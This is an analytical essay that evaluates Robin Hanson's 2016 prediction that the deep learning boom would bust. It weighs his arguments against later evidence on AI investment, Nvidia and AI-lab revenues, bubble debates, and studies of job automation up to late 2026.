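# Robin Hanson's 2016 Forecast That the Deep Learning Boom Would Bust

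## What Hanson argued in December 2016

In December 2016 the economist Robin Hanson argued in *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*, a short post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that deep learning was worthwhile mainly for rare, large problems. He wrote that it could not remake the world economy in two decades, and that a boom based on the hope that it would do so must soon bust. Deep learning is machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks, and machine learning means fitting a program to data instead of writing its rules by hand. A bust here means a lasting fall in investment, activity and expectations after a boom.

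Hanson did AI research from 1984 to 1993, first at Lockheed and then at NASA, and has been on the economics faculty at George Mason University since 1999. He believed machines would eventually advance very far. Six months before the post, he had published *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy run by simulated human brains.

Deep learning was then about four years into its rise. In 2012 a team led by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had won ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, with a deep network. DeepMind, a British company that Google bought in 2014, had built the first program to play the board game Go at the highest level. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a historian's column in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, reports that Google, Facebook and Microsoft were soon putting billions of dollars into acquisitions and research teams. Expectations went well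 beyond what products could do. Hanson, reviewing a book by the writer Calum Chace, quoted its report that Hinton in May 2015 expected machines to show common sense within a decade. The transformer, the network design behind today's large language models (systems trained on large amounts of text and usable for many tasks), did not appear until 2017.

### The booms before this one

The "also" in Hanson's title refers to earlier busts in AI. Ted Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, traces AI as a discipline to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College and counts two busts before the present boom. Early programs relied on logic, which could not handle the complexity of real problems. The ALPAC report of 1966 called machine translation a failure, and the Lighthill report of 1973 was also damning. The first "AI winter", a period of scarce money and low expectations, ran from the mid-1970s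 to 1980.

Expert systems then revived the field. These programs applied rules that engineers had gathered from human specialists. One diagnosed illnesses, and another configured minicomputers for their manufacturer. By 1985 companies were spending about $1 billion a year on expert systems, and new firms sold specialised workstations to run them. But the programs turned out to be expensive to build and maintain, and unreliable at the edge of what their rules covered. Cheaper general-purpose computers also overtook the specialised workstations. Senator adds that even when the software worked, it often handled only a small part of a professional's job. A program that solved diagnosis did little for doctors, who spend most of their time on other things.

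The second AI winter lasted from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. Hanson saw it from inside the field, having worked at Lockheed's AI centre from 1984 to 1989. Rule-based processing remained in use afterwards as a feature of ordinary database software, so a bust in AI has not meant that the technology was worthless or abandoned.

### Large pipes and small pipes

Hanson's argument starts with an analogy to plumbing. An innovation that makes every kind of pipe cheaper could be worth at least as much as people now spend on pipes. An innovation that helps only the largest pipes would lead to spectacular demonstrations and plenty of press coverage, but it would probably be worth less in total because most of the value of pipes is in small ones.

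To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an economy spends 100 a year on pipes, 80 of it on small pipes and 20 on large ones. A method that cuts the cost of all pipes by 30% saves 30, while one that cuts the cost of only large pipes by 30% saves 6. If people also use the second method for a quarter of the small-pipe work because it is fashionable, and it raises costs there by 20%, they waste 4 and the net gain drops to 2. If they use it for half of the small-pipe work, they waste 8 and the economy ends up 2 worse off than before the invention.

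The savings depend heavily on how spending is split between large and small pipes. If 80 goes to large pipes, the large-pipe method saves 24. The calculation also holds the amount of piping fixed, although a cheaper method may lead people to install pipes where there were none. Hanson allowed that a general innovation could bring gains beyond present spending. He did not consider that a large-pipe method might later become cheap enough for small pipes, which is the most obvious way for the analogy to fail.

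### From pipes to data

The pipes stand for what Hanson called prediction technology, meaning methods that estimate an unknown quantity from data. Linear regression, one of the simplest, predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of others. For example, a shop might forecast its sales by starting with a base figure and adding a fixed amount for each degree of warmth and another for each advertisement. Deep learning is one of the more expensive methods.

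As evidence that most of the work is small-pipe work, Hanson cited his most popular tweet to that date, in which he relayed an unnamed computer scientist's opinion that most firms asking for advanced AI needed only linear regression on cleaned-up data. He reported that people who saw such projects from behind the scenes agreed almost universally.

Hanson then explained why a better algorithm would not change much for these firms. Most of them hardly use the large amounts of data they hold, and they get most of their value from simple methods on small datasets. Several obstacles limit this value. A better forecast may add little to the decision it informs. The data may be in the wrong form, or belong to a department that does not want to give up control of it. Using the forecast may require a reorganisation, and the staff may lack the skills. Deep learning removes none of these obstacles and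 also needs plentiful data and scarcer skills, so he expected it to do best on the largest prediction problems.

Hanson thought that fashion was distorting firms' decisions about data analysis, although he granted that in ordinary times there is no strong reason to think they analyse far too much data or far too little. In his account, managers who did not understand the new methods were pressing their subordinates to find uses for them, and the subordinates complied, or appeared to, partly to look skilled. A few firms with enough data would find good large applications. Many others would apply an expensive method to small problems that did not suit it, at a net loss on average, and while showing off the new technique they would neglect the dull work of deciding what to predict and cleaning the data. He said that these losses might outweigh all the gains from the large applications, but he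 declined to conclude that they did.

Hanson's account of office life is plausible, but very little measurement supports it. He introduced the key facts with "I hear", and neither his tweet nor the replies to it are a survey. His premise about scarce skills was also weakening. Communications of the ACM describes how, during the 2010s, deep learning became available in services and code libraries that programmers could use with only a vague idea of how the algorithms worked. This made the method easier to use on small problems, but it didn't clean the data, and it also made it easier for people to misuse the method because it was fashionable.

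### The 47 percent estimate and the signs of a revolution

Hanson argued against the belief that deep learning was the start of a much larger upheaval. His example was the 2013 estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University that about 47 percent of US employment was at risk of computerisation, "perhaps over the next decade or two". He had already objected to their method, but in the 2016 post he assumed the figure was correct for the sake of argument and asked what else would have to be true.

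Hanson reasoned that if prediction technology brought about a change that large, it would create value equal to a substantial fraction of the world economy, and the industry supplying it would take in a similar fraction of world income. That industry was tiny in 2016, so it would have to grow enormously in a short time, and the start of that growth should be visible. He expected to see more prediction activity, an "awe-inspiring rate of success" in that activity, and huge new revenue across a very wide range of applications. He did see more activity, but he was hearing that its success rate was the opposite of awe-inspiring.

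He also wrote that the prospect of such revenue should have raised stock values in the area far more than it had. He added this sentence later. It is labeled "Added" on his blog and is missing from the version of *This AI boom will also bust* that the technology site TechSpot reprinted. Share prices would soar both at the start of a real revolution and in a bubble, so a rise would not show which was happening.

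The reasoning has two weaknesses. First, Frey and Osborne wrote of US jobs "at risk", whereas Hanson's test requires much more: jobs actually automated and a transformed world economy. Second, an industry's income is an imperfect measure of the value of its technology. If competition drives down the price of a useful technology, most of the benefit goes to customers, and the industry that sells it can stay small while the economy around it changes a lot.

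Hanson allowed for exceptions and named self-driving cars as a likely one, because good prediction is very valuable there and the right data is plentiful. But he wrote that even if self-driving vehicles displaced most drivers within a few decades, that rate of job automation would be within the historical range. Clearly exceeding that range would take "another ten jobs that big" in the same period, and even that would be less than half of all jobs in two decades.

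### Why he expected slow, steady automation

The appeal to history comes from an earlier post, *This Time Isn't Different*, which Hanson built around a parable he had written in about 1986. The post probably dates from November 2014, because Hanson (2014) dates it to "a month ago" in *AI Boom Bet Offers*, a follow-up from early December of that year.

In the parable, a prospector brings a large gold nugget to a kingdom where gold is scarce. The king funds a gold centre and fills it with academics whose recent papers on gold closely resemble their earlier papers on silver. They buy bulldozers and dig in a field chosen because it is easy to drive on. When they find nothing, they turn to research on better tools and build demonstration hills of sand, filled with polished gold bars, in view of the castle. The barons get money to dig in rich jewellers' backyards. A few old-fashioned people who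 pan for gold in remote streams have some success, which the theorists attribute to luck. After years of this, the king cuts off the funds. A postscript adds that the hills did contain gold and still do.

Hanson wrote this story during the expert systems boom, so it holds up well as a forecast of that bust. In the story, the spending fails because people put the money into impressive tools in convenient places. He made a similar complaint about deep learning thirty years later.

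In the 2014 post, Hanson also wrote that booms of alarm about automation have come every few decades for centuries, while machines displaced workers at a slow and steady rate. This series is longer than that of the two AI winters, and it concerns jobs instead of research money. Hanson proposed that displacement is steady because the machine ability needed to take over a job varies by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and jobs are spread fairly evenly across that range.

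If jobs are spread evenly over *N* factors of ten, and machines take *T* years to become ten times better, then machines displace 1/(*N* × *T*) of all jobs each year. With the invented values *N* = 20 and *T* = 5, that is 1% a year. In two decades, machines become 10,000 times better, pass four of the twenty factors of ten, and displace a fifth of the workforce. The total share of jobs displaced therefore grows linearly while machines improve exponentially. If half of all jobs were instead concentrated in those four factors of ten, half would be displaced in the same twenty years.

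The argument therefore depends on whether the jobs still to be automated are bunched together. Hanson (2015), in *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*, a review of Martin Ford's book *Rise of the Robots*, said there was no particular reason to expect a bunch. Computer prices had fallen dramatically for 70 years while the rate of displacement had held "pretty steady", so he inferred that jobs were evenly spread. The inference is sound for jobs that machines have already taken over, but it is much weaker evidence about the jobs that remain. It also needs data that he seems not to have had, since later in the same review he wished for a time series of past displacement rates.

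Hanson also based his expectation of slow progress on conversations with experienced AI researchers, whom he asked how far their own subfield had come in the past 20 years. A typical answer was 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability, with no noticeable acceleration. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Hanson acknowledged that the survey was small and informal and might mislead. The projection also assumes a constant pace, which a new method might change.

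### Four claims to score

The 2016 post contains four claims that can come out differently.

| Claim | Period | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The value of deep learning is confined to rare, large problems | None given | Wide and profitable use on small, everyday tasks |
| Most current attempts to apply deep learning lose value against older methods | Around 2016 | Comparisons of real projects from those years |
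| Deep learning will not remake the world economy in two decades | December 2016 to December 2036 | Automation of about half of all jobs, or an industry that takes a substantial fraction of world income |
| To the extent that the boom rests on hopes of such a change, it must soon bust | "Soon" | Lasting growth in a boom that plainly rests on those hopes |

A technology could spread to millions of small tasks and still leave the world economy recognisable. The claim about large problems would then be wrong, but the two-decade claim would be right. Probably no one will ever score the claim about current attempts properly, because doing so would require records of what firms gained from their projects and what they would have gained from a simpler method.

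Hanson's last claim, that the boom will bust, is the hardest to pin down. The title states it flatly, but the post's closing sentence makes it conditional. He forecast losses only on money invested in the hope of a transformed economy, not on money invested in better advertising and photo search, and nobody recorded how much went to each. If the boom doesn't bust, a defender can therefore say that it rested on something more solid. Likewise, a critic could discount a crash brought on by high interest rates, because it would seem to fulfil the forecast without confirming anything Hanson said about deep learning.

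Hanson gave no date for "soon". It must mean well short of the two decades in the neighbouring claim, but it could mean two years or eight. He had been more exact in a December 2014 post, where he offered 20-to-1 odds that computer and electronics hardware would not rise above 5% of the US economy by 2025 and named the government statistic that would settle the bet.

Hanson also did not say how large a fall would count as a bust. Senator distinguishes three ways for a boom to end: disillusionment, when funding runs out and firms close their pilot projects; realism, when expectations sink slowly to what the technology can do; and explosion, when the technology meets expectations and transforms the world. Disillusionment would clearly be a bust and explosion would not, but realism could count either way, depending on how much investment falls along with expectations. Hanson wrote "this boom"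 about firms fitting networks to their own data, before large language models existed, so anyone scoring his forecast has to decide whether later investment in those models belongs to the same boom or a new one.

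## Investment, revenue and use since 2016

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for deep learning, was reporting its data-centre sales separately well before Hanson wrote his post. Those sales are other companies' spending, so they provide a continuous record of investment in the boom. They were $240 million in the quarter to October 2016, the last one Nvidia had reported when the post appeared. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, they were $107.6 billion, about 450 times as much and 110% more than a year earlier. The yearly figures below come from the company's annual reports.

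| Fiscal year (ends the following January) | Nvidia's data-centre revenue | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $0.83 billion | +145% |
| 2017 | $1.9 billion | +133% |
| 2018 | $2.9 billion | +52% |
| 2019 | $3.0 billion | +2% |
| 2020 | $6.7 billion | +124% |
| 2021 | $10.6 billion | +58% |
| 2022 | $15.0 billion | +41% |
| 2023 | $47.5 billion | +217% |
| 2024 | $115.2 billion | +142% |
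| 2025 | $193.7 billion | +68% |

The series overstates the growth a little, because Nvidia bought a maker of networking equipment in 2020 and has counted its sales here since.

The companies that now sell AI models earned almost nothing in 2016. OpenAI was a year-old non-profit laboratory, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was founded in 2021. Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $87 million in January 2024 to $1 billion that December and $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025, according to its prospectus, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026).

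OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $40 billion in August 2026, roughly double the figure at the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). By November it was about $50 billion but had not grown in two months, and revenue for the quarter was running nearly 20% below the company's projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). OpenAI's chat program, ChatGPT, had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026.

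Hanson wrote that a real revolution should bring huge new revenue and much higher stock values, and both have arrived. Nvidia was worth $3.6 trillion in November 2026, and Anthropic ended its first day on the stock market worth about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The two laboratories' combined revenue, about $118 billion a year at recent rates, is still only around a thousandth of world output.

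Their costs are also enormous. Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, although *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) attributes $34 billion of that to an accounting charge. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company returned to an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 as its growth slowed. Its revenue that quarter was $17 billion, equivalent to $68 billion a year. Anthropic has committed to spending about $900.9 billion on computing, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months. It therefore needs either rapid growth or steady outside funding.

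### The years that came closest to a bust

If a bust is defined as a fall of at least 30%, lasting two years, in both private funding for AI and sales of AI equipment, there has been none since 2016. In one period, only one of the two fell that far for that long.

The first dip came in late 2018, when large cloud-computing companies paused their purchases. Nvidia's data-centre sales fell by 20% in two quarters, from $792 million to $634 million. Its shares lost more than half their value between October and December, mostly because cryptocurrency miners had stopped buying its gaming chips. By January 2020 data-centre sales had reached a new high.

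The evidence for Hanson's forecast is stronger in 2022 and 2023. Interest rates rose, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost a third of its value in 2022. According to Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, private investment in AI fell by 26.7% that year, its first fall in a decade, and by another 7.2% in 2023, which left it about a third below its 2021 level. Much of the earlier investment had gone to the kind of company Hanson described, which built models for particular tasks. But Nvidia's data-centre sales grew in 2022 and tripled in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and private investment in AI rose by 44.5% in 2024. If "soon" meant six years, the forecast could have seemed partly right for a few months, although funding for almost every kind of new company was falling at the time.

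Share prices alone are a poor guide to whether the boom has bust. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* lists three recent peaks in the valuation of American shares, ending in 2018, 2020 and 2022. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by 20% to 33% after these peaks, compared with 49% after the dot-com bubble, the boom in internet shares that ended in 2000.

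Another slump came in the autumn of 2026. Nvidia's shares nearly halved from their record of 6 October, then recovered to about 34% below it by 1 December (The Korea Times, 2026, *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover*). The same article attributes the wider market's fall mainly to doubts that AI will earn enough to justify the investment. *Nvidia spy drama sparks second stock market shock in a week* (Rahman, 2026) linked one drop to fears that a Democratic victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres, and the next to an investigation into whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Later in November the US securities regulator was examining Nvidia's accounts (Dina, 2026, *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008*). Huang's return as chief executive helped the shares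 recover, but they fell another 7.36% on 4 December, and *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (EconoTimes, 2026) again points to doubts about revenue.

The slump has not reduced spending so far. Nvidia's sales doubled over the year, and Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of shares during the turmoil, in the largest public offering ever.

### Why small uses became worth the cost

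In late 2026, AI systems solve open problems in mathematics and write working software from instructions in ordinary language. In *What the AI doomsters get wrong*, the columnist Wolfgang Munchau (2026) describes building a media app in one night by having ChatGPT write detailed instructions for Claude. Anthropic's models have also found a theoretical way to crack mathematical problems that protect encrypted data, although nobody can yet use it in a practical attack. A single model can write a program, summarise a contract or answer a customer's question.

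This range undermines Hanson's first claim, that deep learning pays only on rare, large problems. In 2016 each application needed its own data, its own trained network and specialists to build it. A large language model is trained once, at great expense, and millions of people can then apply it to small tasks by typing a request.

In an invented example, having a machine sort customers' complaints would be worth $10,000 a year to a firm. A custom model costs $50,000, so the firm would need five years to break even. A $500 subscription to a general model would leave it $9,500 ahead in the first year. In Hanson's analogy, the method for large pipes became cheap enough for small ones.

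The example leaves out the cost of checking the output, which may be necessary. If checking takes $9,600 of staff time, the firm is $100 worse off than before. The price may also rise, since the laboratories are still losing money, but that would matter less here because the task would remain worth automating at any total cost below $10,000.

In the discussion of Hanson's post on the forum LessWrong, a commenter asked at the time whether deep learning would bust or give way to more general designs that need less supervision and data. The second outcome is closer to what happened. Hanson's first claim described the methods of 2016 reasonably well, but he presented it as a limit on the technology's total impact, and that forecast has failed.

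### How many company projects pay off

Hanson's complaint about fashion has held up better. The consultant Amy Webb told Fortune (2026) that she expected something like a bust in corporate AI spending. In her view, chief executives are all buying large amounts of AI and none are budgeting for what it will cost. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) cites studies by the MIT Media Lab and the consultancy McKinsey suggesting that most businesses were not yet getting meaningful returns.

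The MIT study *The GenAI Divide* (2025) became famous for its finding that 95% of organisations had earned nothing measurable from generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. It drew on a review of more than 300 public AI projects, interviews with people at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders at conferences. The sample was small and not random, and many of the projects were young. The study also found that about 40% of organisations had put general chat programs into use, but only 5% had got a custom or task-specific tool into production, a gap one would expect from the cost argument.

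McKinsey's *The State of AI* (2025) is based on a larger survey, of 1,993 people in 105 countries. About 88% said that their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, but only 39% reported any effect on its overall operating profit. These are managers' own estimates, and managers may misjudge projects they have championed. Still, the success rate is far from the "awe-inspiring" rate that Hanson expected to see at the start of a revolution.

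Whether firms would do better with simpler methods depends on their data, much of which is stored in tables of numbers and categories. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?*, compared methods on 45 datasets and found that models combining many simple branching rules beat deep networks on tables of around 10,000 rows. This supported Hanson's advice. Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, then beat the older methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows with a network trained once, in advance, on millions of artificial tables. General training is thus starting to help even on the small prediction problems Hanson had in mind. For a firm with a few hundred clean rows and one number to forecast, linear regression may still be enough.

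None of this settles Hanson's second claim, that most attempts to apply deep learning around 2016 produced less value than older methods would have. The surveys cover different technology nine years later, and they did not measure what a simpler method would have earned. A project that failed to raise profits may still have done better than it would have with linear regression. The closest thing to direct evidence is another comment on the LessWrong copy of the post, from someone who had worked on neural networks that summer. The commenter spent almost all of that time getting good training data, and judged that with good data the previous method would have worked just as well, and faster. This matches Hanson's account, but it is one person's experience of a learning exercise, and it is unknown how common such experiences were in 2016.

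### Is it a bubble?

On 12 November 2026, in the middle of the slump, the economists Paul Krugman, Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman discussed whether the AI boom was a bubble, and none of them was sure. In the transcript, which Krugman (2026) published as *bubbel trubbel*, Bernstein called the boom "probably a bubble", mainly because of the gap between what the technology companies are spending and what they can plausibly earn. He had grown more worried since 2025 because the companies, which at first paid for much of the building with their own cash, now borrow heavily. He also expected AI to raise productivity significantly, perhaps transformationally, and saw no contradiction between the two views.

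Furman explained why customers may get most of the benefit of AI while the companies that paid for the data centres do not recover their money. Google could take 90% of the search market, but users of AI models can easily switch from one to another, and Claude will even help a customer move to ChatGPT. As models improve, older and cheaper ones also become good enough for most purposes. Both tendencies push prices down.

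He then gave two reasons not to trust this argument too far. The first was that he had called Tesla a bubble in April 2017, because it made fewer than 100,000 cars and was worth more than Ford or General Motors. Its shares have since risen by about 2,000%. The second was what he called "small probabilities of infinity". In an invented example, a 5% chance that Anthropic will one day be worth $35 trillion would by itself justify a value of $1.75 trillion today. An ordinary earnings forecast cannot disprove such a valuation. Hanson said the 2016 boom rested partly on a very similar grand hope.

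Krugman recalled that the technology was important in the dot-com years, but the big spenders captured little of the gain. But he now saw little of the popular enthusiasm of the late 1990s, when bars showed financial news instead of sport. Established companies are doing most of the investing this time, although their cash flow no longer covers it.

Other economists argue more definitely that the boom will end. Dean Baker argued that the bubble was already starting to pop, pointing to rising borrowing costs at CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing (reported in Graham and Janis, 2026, *Economist Dean Baker explains why AI Bubble is starting to POP!*). Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, argued in a 2026 working paper that the boom cannot last because AI's net effect on productivity will be too small to justify the spending. Of these arguments, Storm's is the closest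 to Hanson's because it predicts failure from the technology's limited usefulness. Storm had also argued in an earlier paper that the specialised chips may be obsolete within two or three years, leaving companies repaying loans on equipment that no longer earns much.

Munchau doubts that a crash is coming. On 9 November, he called a 4.8% fall in the Nasdaq a correction and argued that rivalry with China would stop any American government from crippling the industry. His view of the fall soon looked weaker, because the market dropped further that month. Rivalry with China is a reason for political support to continue, but that support does not guarantee investors a profit.

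### A bet on a crash by the end of 2026

Two people put money on the question in 2025. Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, set odds of $5,000 to $25,000: Remmelt, who expected a crash by 2029, pays $5,000 if none comes by the end of 2026, and Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader, pays $25,000 if one does. A crash requires at least two of three things:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
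- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

Remmelt needed a better than one in six chance of winning to expect a profit. He lowered his original guess to about one in four and later to one in eight, which meant an expected loss of $1,250. Abramovitch put Remmelt's chance at about 4%.

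Abramovitch has in effect won. Anthropic passed its threshold within the first nine months of 2025, and its revenue so far in 2026 is 83 times the threshold. OpenAI is also far above its threshold, so even a collapse at Nvidia in December could satisfy only one condition. Nvidia's latest quarterly figure was nearly 13 times the required minimum.

The bet is weaker evidence on the bubble than these margins suggest. Remmelt thought a crash was most likely to come in investment, while customers kept paying for subscriptions, and the agreed terms would largely miss such a crash. He had proposed measuring venture funding and Anthropic's valuation, but he and Abramovitch could not find a measure they both trusted. Abramovitch wanted to exclude falls caused by interest rates, tariffs or the wider market, and anyone scoring Hanson's forecast has the same difficulty separating out those causes.

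### What a crash would mean for the 2016 forecast

A crash in 2027 would come more than ten years after Hanson wrote that the boom "must soon bust", and more than halfway through his own two-decade window. Nvidia's data-centre sales would have to fall by 99.8% to return to their level of late 2016. Furman said of his Tesla call that no later collapse could make him right, and the same reasoning applies to Hanson's forecast. That forecast made a substantive claim because it said "soon", since booms usually end at some point and an undated forecast of a bust will probably come true eventually.

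The cause of a crash would matter as well as its date. According to EconoFact, a boom can end in dashed expectations, where the technology does less for the economy than people hoped, or in a profitability bust, where the gains are real but investors fail to capture them. Share prices can collapse in either case. American railroad companies borrowed heavily and many went bankrupt around the panic of 1873, but railways later became a foundation of the economy. After the dot-com crash, Google and Facebook found ways to make the internet very profitable.

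Like Storm's argument, Hanson's argument from pipes predicts disappointed expectations. Furman's worry about easy switching and falling prices points to a profitability bust, in which AI becomes so cheap and widely available that its makers cannot recover their spending. Such a bust would fit the title of Hanson's post but contradict its reasoning, because he argued that deep learning could not provide cheap AI for millions of small uses.

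## Studies of jobs and growth since 2016

Nvidia's sales show how much companies spend on AI. Hanson's third claim, that deep learning will not remake the world economy by December 2036, concerns how this spending affects everyone else's work and income. Half of the 20-year forecast period has passed, and economists have looked for early signs of such a change in job descriptions, employment counts and growth figures.

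### Scholl and Hanson's study

Hanson did one of these searches himself, with Keller Scholl, a student at the Pardee RAND Graduate School. They reasoned that a new kind of automation should change how much automation there is, or which jobs get it. *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson 2019) used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of US job were between 1999 and 2019. The reports come from O*NET, a Department of Labor database that describes each job by hundreds of features.

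Pay, employment and two published measures of vulnerability to automation explained about 15% of the variation in reported automation. The 25 most informative job features explained about 55%, and adding pay, employment and the vulnerability measures barely improved the prediction. The best single predictor was whether equipment sets the pace of the work, which was already a sign of automation on the assembly line. Features like this had not lost predictive power by 2019, though they should have lost some if deep learning had begun to take over a different sort of work.

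Scholl and Hanson also found that jobs that became more automated did not, on average, lose pay or workers. Hanson reported in *Automation*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that only one of six statistical terms showed a significant effect, and that effect was toward higher employment. Even that result may be due to chance, because six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time.

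The average level of reported automation did not change significantly either, but this result is less secure. Scholl and Hanson could not rule out that the experts' standards had drifted, in which case automation "may have increased greatly". They also found that jobs had gained features that suit automation, enough to raise its expected level by about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread). Reported automation stayed flat anyway, which makes drift more plausible, since people may have gradually come to expect more of a job before calling it automated.

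Sampson's *Predicting Job Automation* (2024) supports the same conclusion. It compared O*NET scores from 2011 and 2023 for 397 recently updated jobs. Workers rate how automated their job is from 1 to 5, and the average fell by 0.12 points even though offices and warehouses plainly gained machines over that period. Sampson suggests that people once counted a word processor as automation and no longer do. The survey also misses jobs that machines have taken over completely, because those jobs have no workers to survey.

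Averages across occupations can also hide large effects. Aaronson and Phelan (2020), in *The Evolution of Technological Substitution in Low-Wage Labor Markets*, found that automation of low-wage work sped up and spread to more kinds of job after the 2008 financial crisis. This automation reduced employment in routine jobs and raised demand for jobs that involve dealing with people. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, explain why the effects may cancel out. When machines take over the simple tasks in a job, the remaining work demands more expertise, but when they take over the difficult tasks, more people can do the job. Autor gave an example of each in a talk reported in Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs*. Proofreaders' wages rose as their numbers fell, while the number of taxi drivers rose by 249% between 2000 and 2020 and their wages stagnated.

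Scholl and Hanson's data end in 2019, before large language models came into wide use. In May 2025 Hanson added a note to the Overcoming Bias post *No Recent Automation Revolution*, saying that according to Scholl five more years of data did not change the results much, but he gave no figures. O*NET renews its surveys for only about 100 jobs a year, so five years of updates would cover perhaps 500 of the 832 job types, and many of those surveys were done before ChatGPT. The study is good evidence that no automation revolution was under way in the 2010s, but it provides little evidence about the years since.

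### How the 47 percent estimate has fared

To make their estimate, Frey and Osborne met with a group of machine learning specialists at a workshop at Oxford in 2013, and together they judged by hand whether each of 70 occupations could be fully automated. They marked 37 as automatable and 33 as not. Frey and Osborne then fitted a statistical model that related these judgments to nine job features they regarded as obstacles to automation, such as originality and finger dexterity. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation. Occupations that scored 70% or more counted as high-risk, and they employed 47% of US workers.

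Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, found problems at almost every step of Frey and Osborne's method. Frey and Osborne had listed finger dexterity as an obstacle to automation, yet their model gave higher probabilities of automation to jobs that need more of it. Their cut-off for high risk was also arbitrary. Lowering it to 50% puts 64% of workers at high risk, and raising it to 90% leaves only 31%. Coelli and Borland also objected that the specialists had marked accountants as fully automatable, although accountants have to interpret a company's records. That objection is weaker now, because large language models do a good deal of interpretive work.

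Between 2013 and 2018, employment in the high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4%, compared with 10.9% in the rest. Personal care aides, one of the high-risk occupations, nearly doubled in number. Frey and Osborne's probabilities explained only 2.4% of the variation in growth between occupations, and they added nothing useful once Coelli and Borland accounted for whether the work was routine. Sampson found that the probabilities by themselves explained none of the change in reported automation between 2011 and 2023.

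Frey and Osborne said they were not forecasting how many jobs machines would take over, but many people quoted their 47% figure as a forecast of job losses. Michael Handel tested that reading in a 2022 review for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics by following 27 occupations that well-known works on automation had named as vulnerable. Their combined employment grew from 31.2 million in 2008 to 33.5 million in 2019, and their share of all US jobs stayed near 21%. The number of interpreters and translators rose 49% between 2008 and 2018, while machine translation improved rapidly. Telemarketing jobs fell 51%, but the Bureau's researchers attributed this mostly to do-not-call registries and caller ID.

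Handel's figures also stop in 2019. They show that mass displacement had not begun by then, but it could still begin later.

### Driving and ten more jobs that big

Hanson's threshold for a clear break with the past was the loss of driving jobs and ten other occupations of the same size, which he said would still be less than half of all jobs. Readers can check this threshold against official employment figures.

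Singulariki's *Motor Vehicle Operators*, a page that restates Bureau of Labor Statistics data, lists 4,328,760 employed drivers of all kinds in May 2024. The bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) puts total employment at 155,495,730 a year later, so driving is about 2.8% of US jobs. Neither figure includes self-employed workers, such as many taxi drivers. The last row of the table therefore adds an invented figure of 1.5 million self-employed drivers and compares the result with a broader total of 170.3 million jobs.

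| What counts as driving | Jobs | Share of US jobs | Share with ten more jobs that big |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy trucks only (2019) | 2.0 million | 1.2% | 14% |
| All employed drivers | 4.3 million | 2.8% | 31% |
| All drivers, with 1.5 million self-employed | 5.8 million | 3.4% | 38% |

Hanson's arithmetic holds in every row. On the middle definition, driving and ten more jobs of its size fall 19 percentage points short of half, or about 30 million jobs. It would take 18 jobs of that size to reach half. The United States does not have ten other single occupations that large. The biggest, home health and personal care aides, has 4.3 million workers, and retail sales and fast-food work have 3.9 million each.

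The historical record also supports Hanson on driving jobs alone, since losing all of them would be well within the range of past job losses. Handel found that the occupations that shrank by more than 5% between 1999 and 2018 lost a total of 8.5 million jobs, or 7.4% of all jobs in 1999. This total includes losses to foreign trade and changing tastes but leaves out automation in occupations that kept growing. Farming fell from about 40% of US employment in 1900 to about 2% in 2000, an average of nearly 8 percentage points every two decades.

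The same record suggests that Hanson set his threshold for a clear break too high. His threshold, the loss of eleven occupations the size of driving, is about four times the loss that Handel measured. If machines displaced 15% of workers in two decades, double the recorded rate, most economists would call it a break with the past, but it would be only half of Hanson's threshold.

### Driverless taxis

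Self-driving cars, the exception Hanson named, now carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported in February 2026 that it provided more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. It aimed for a million a week by the end of the year.

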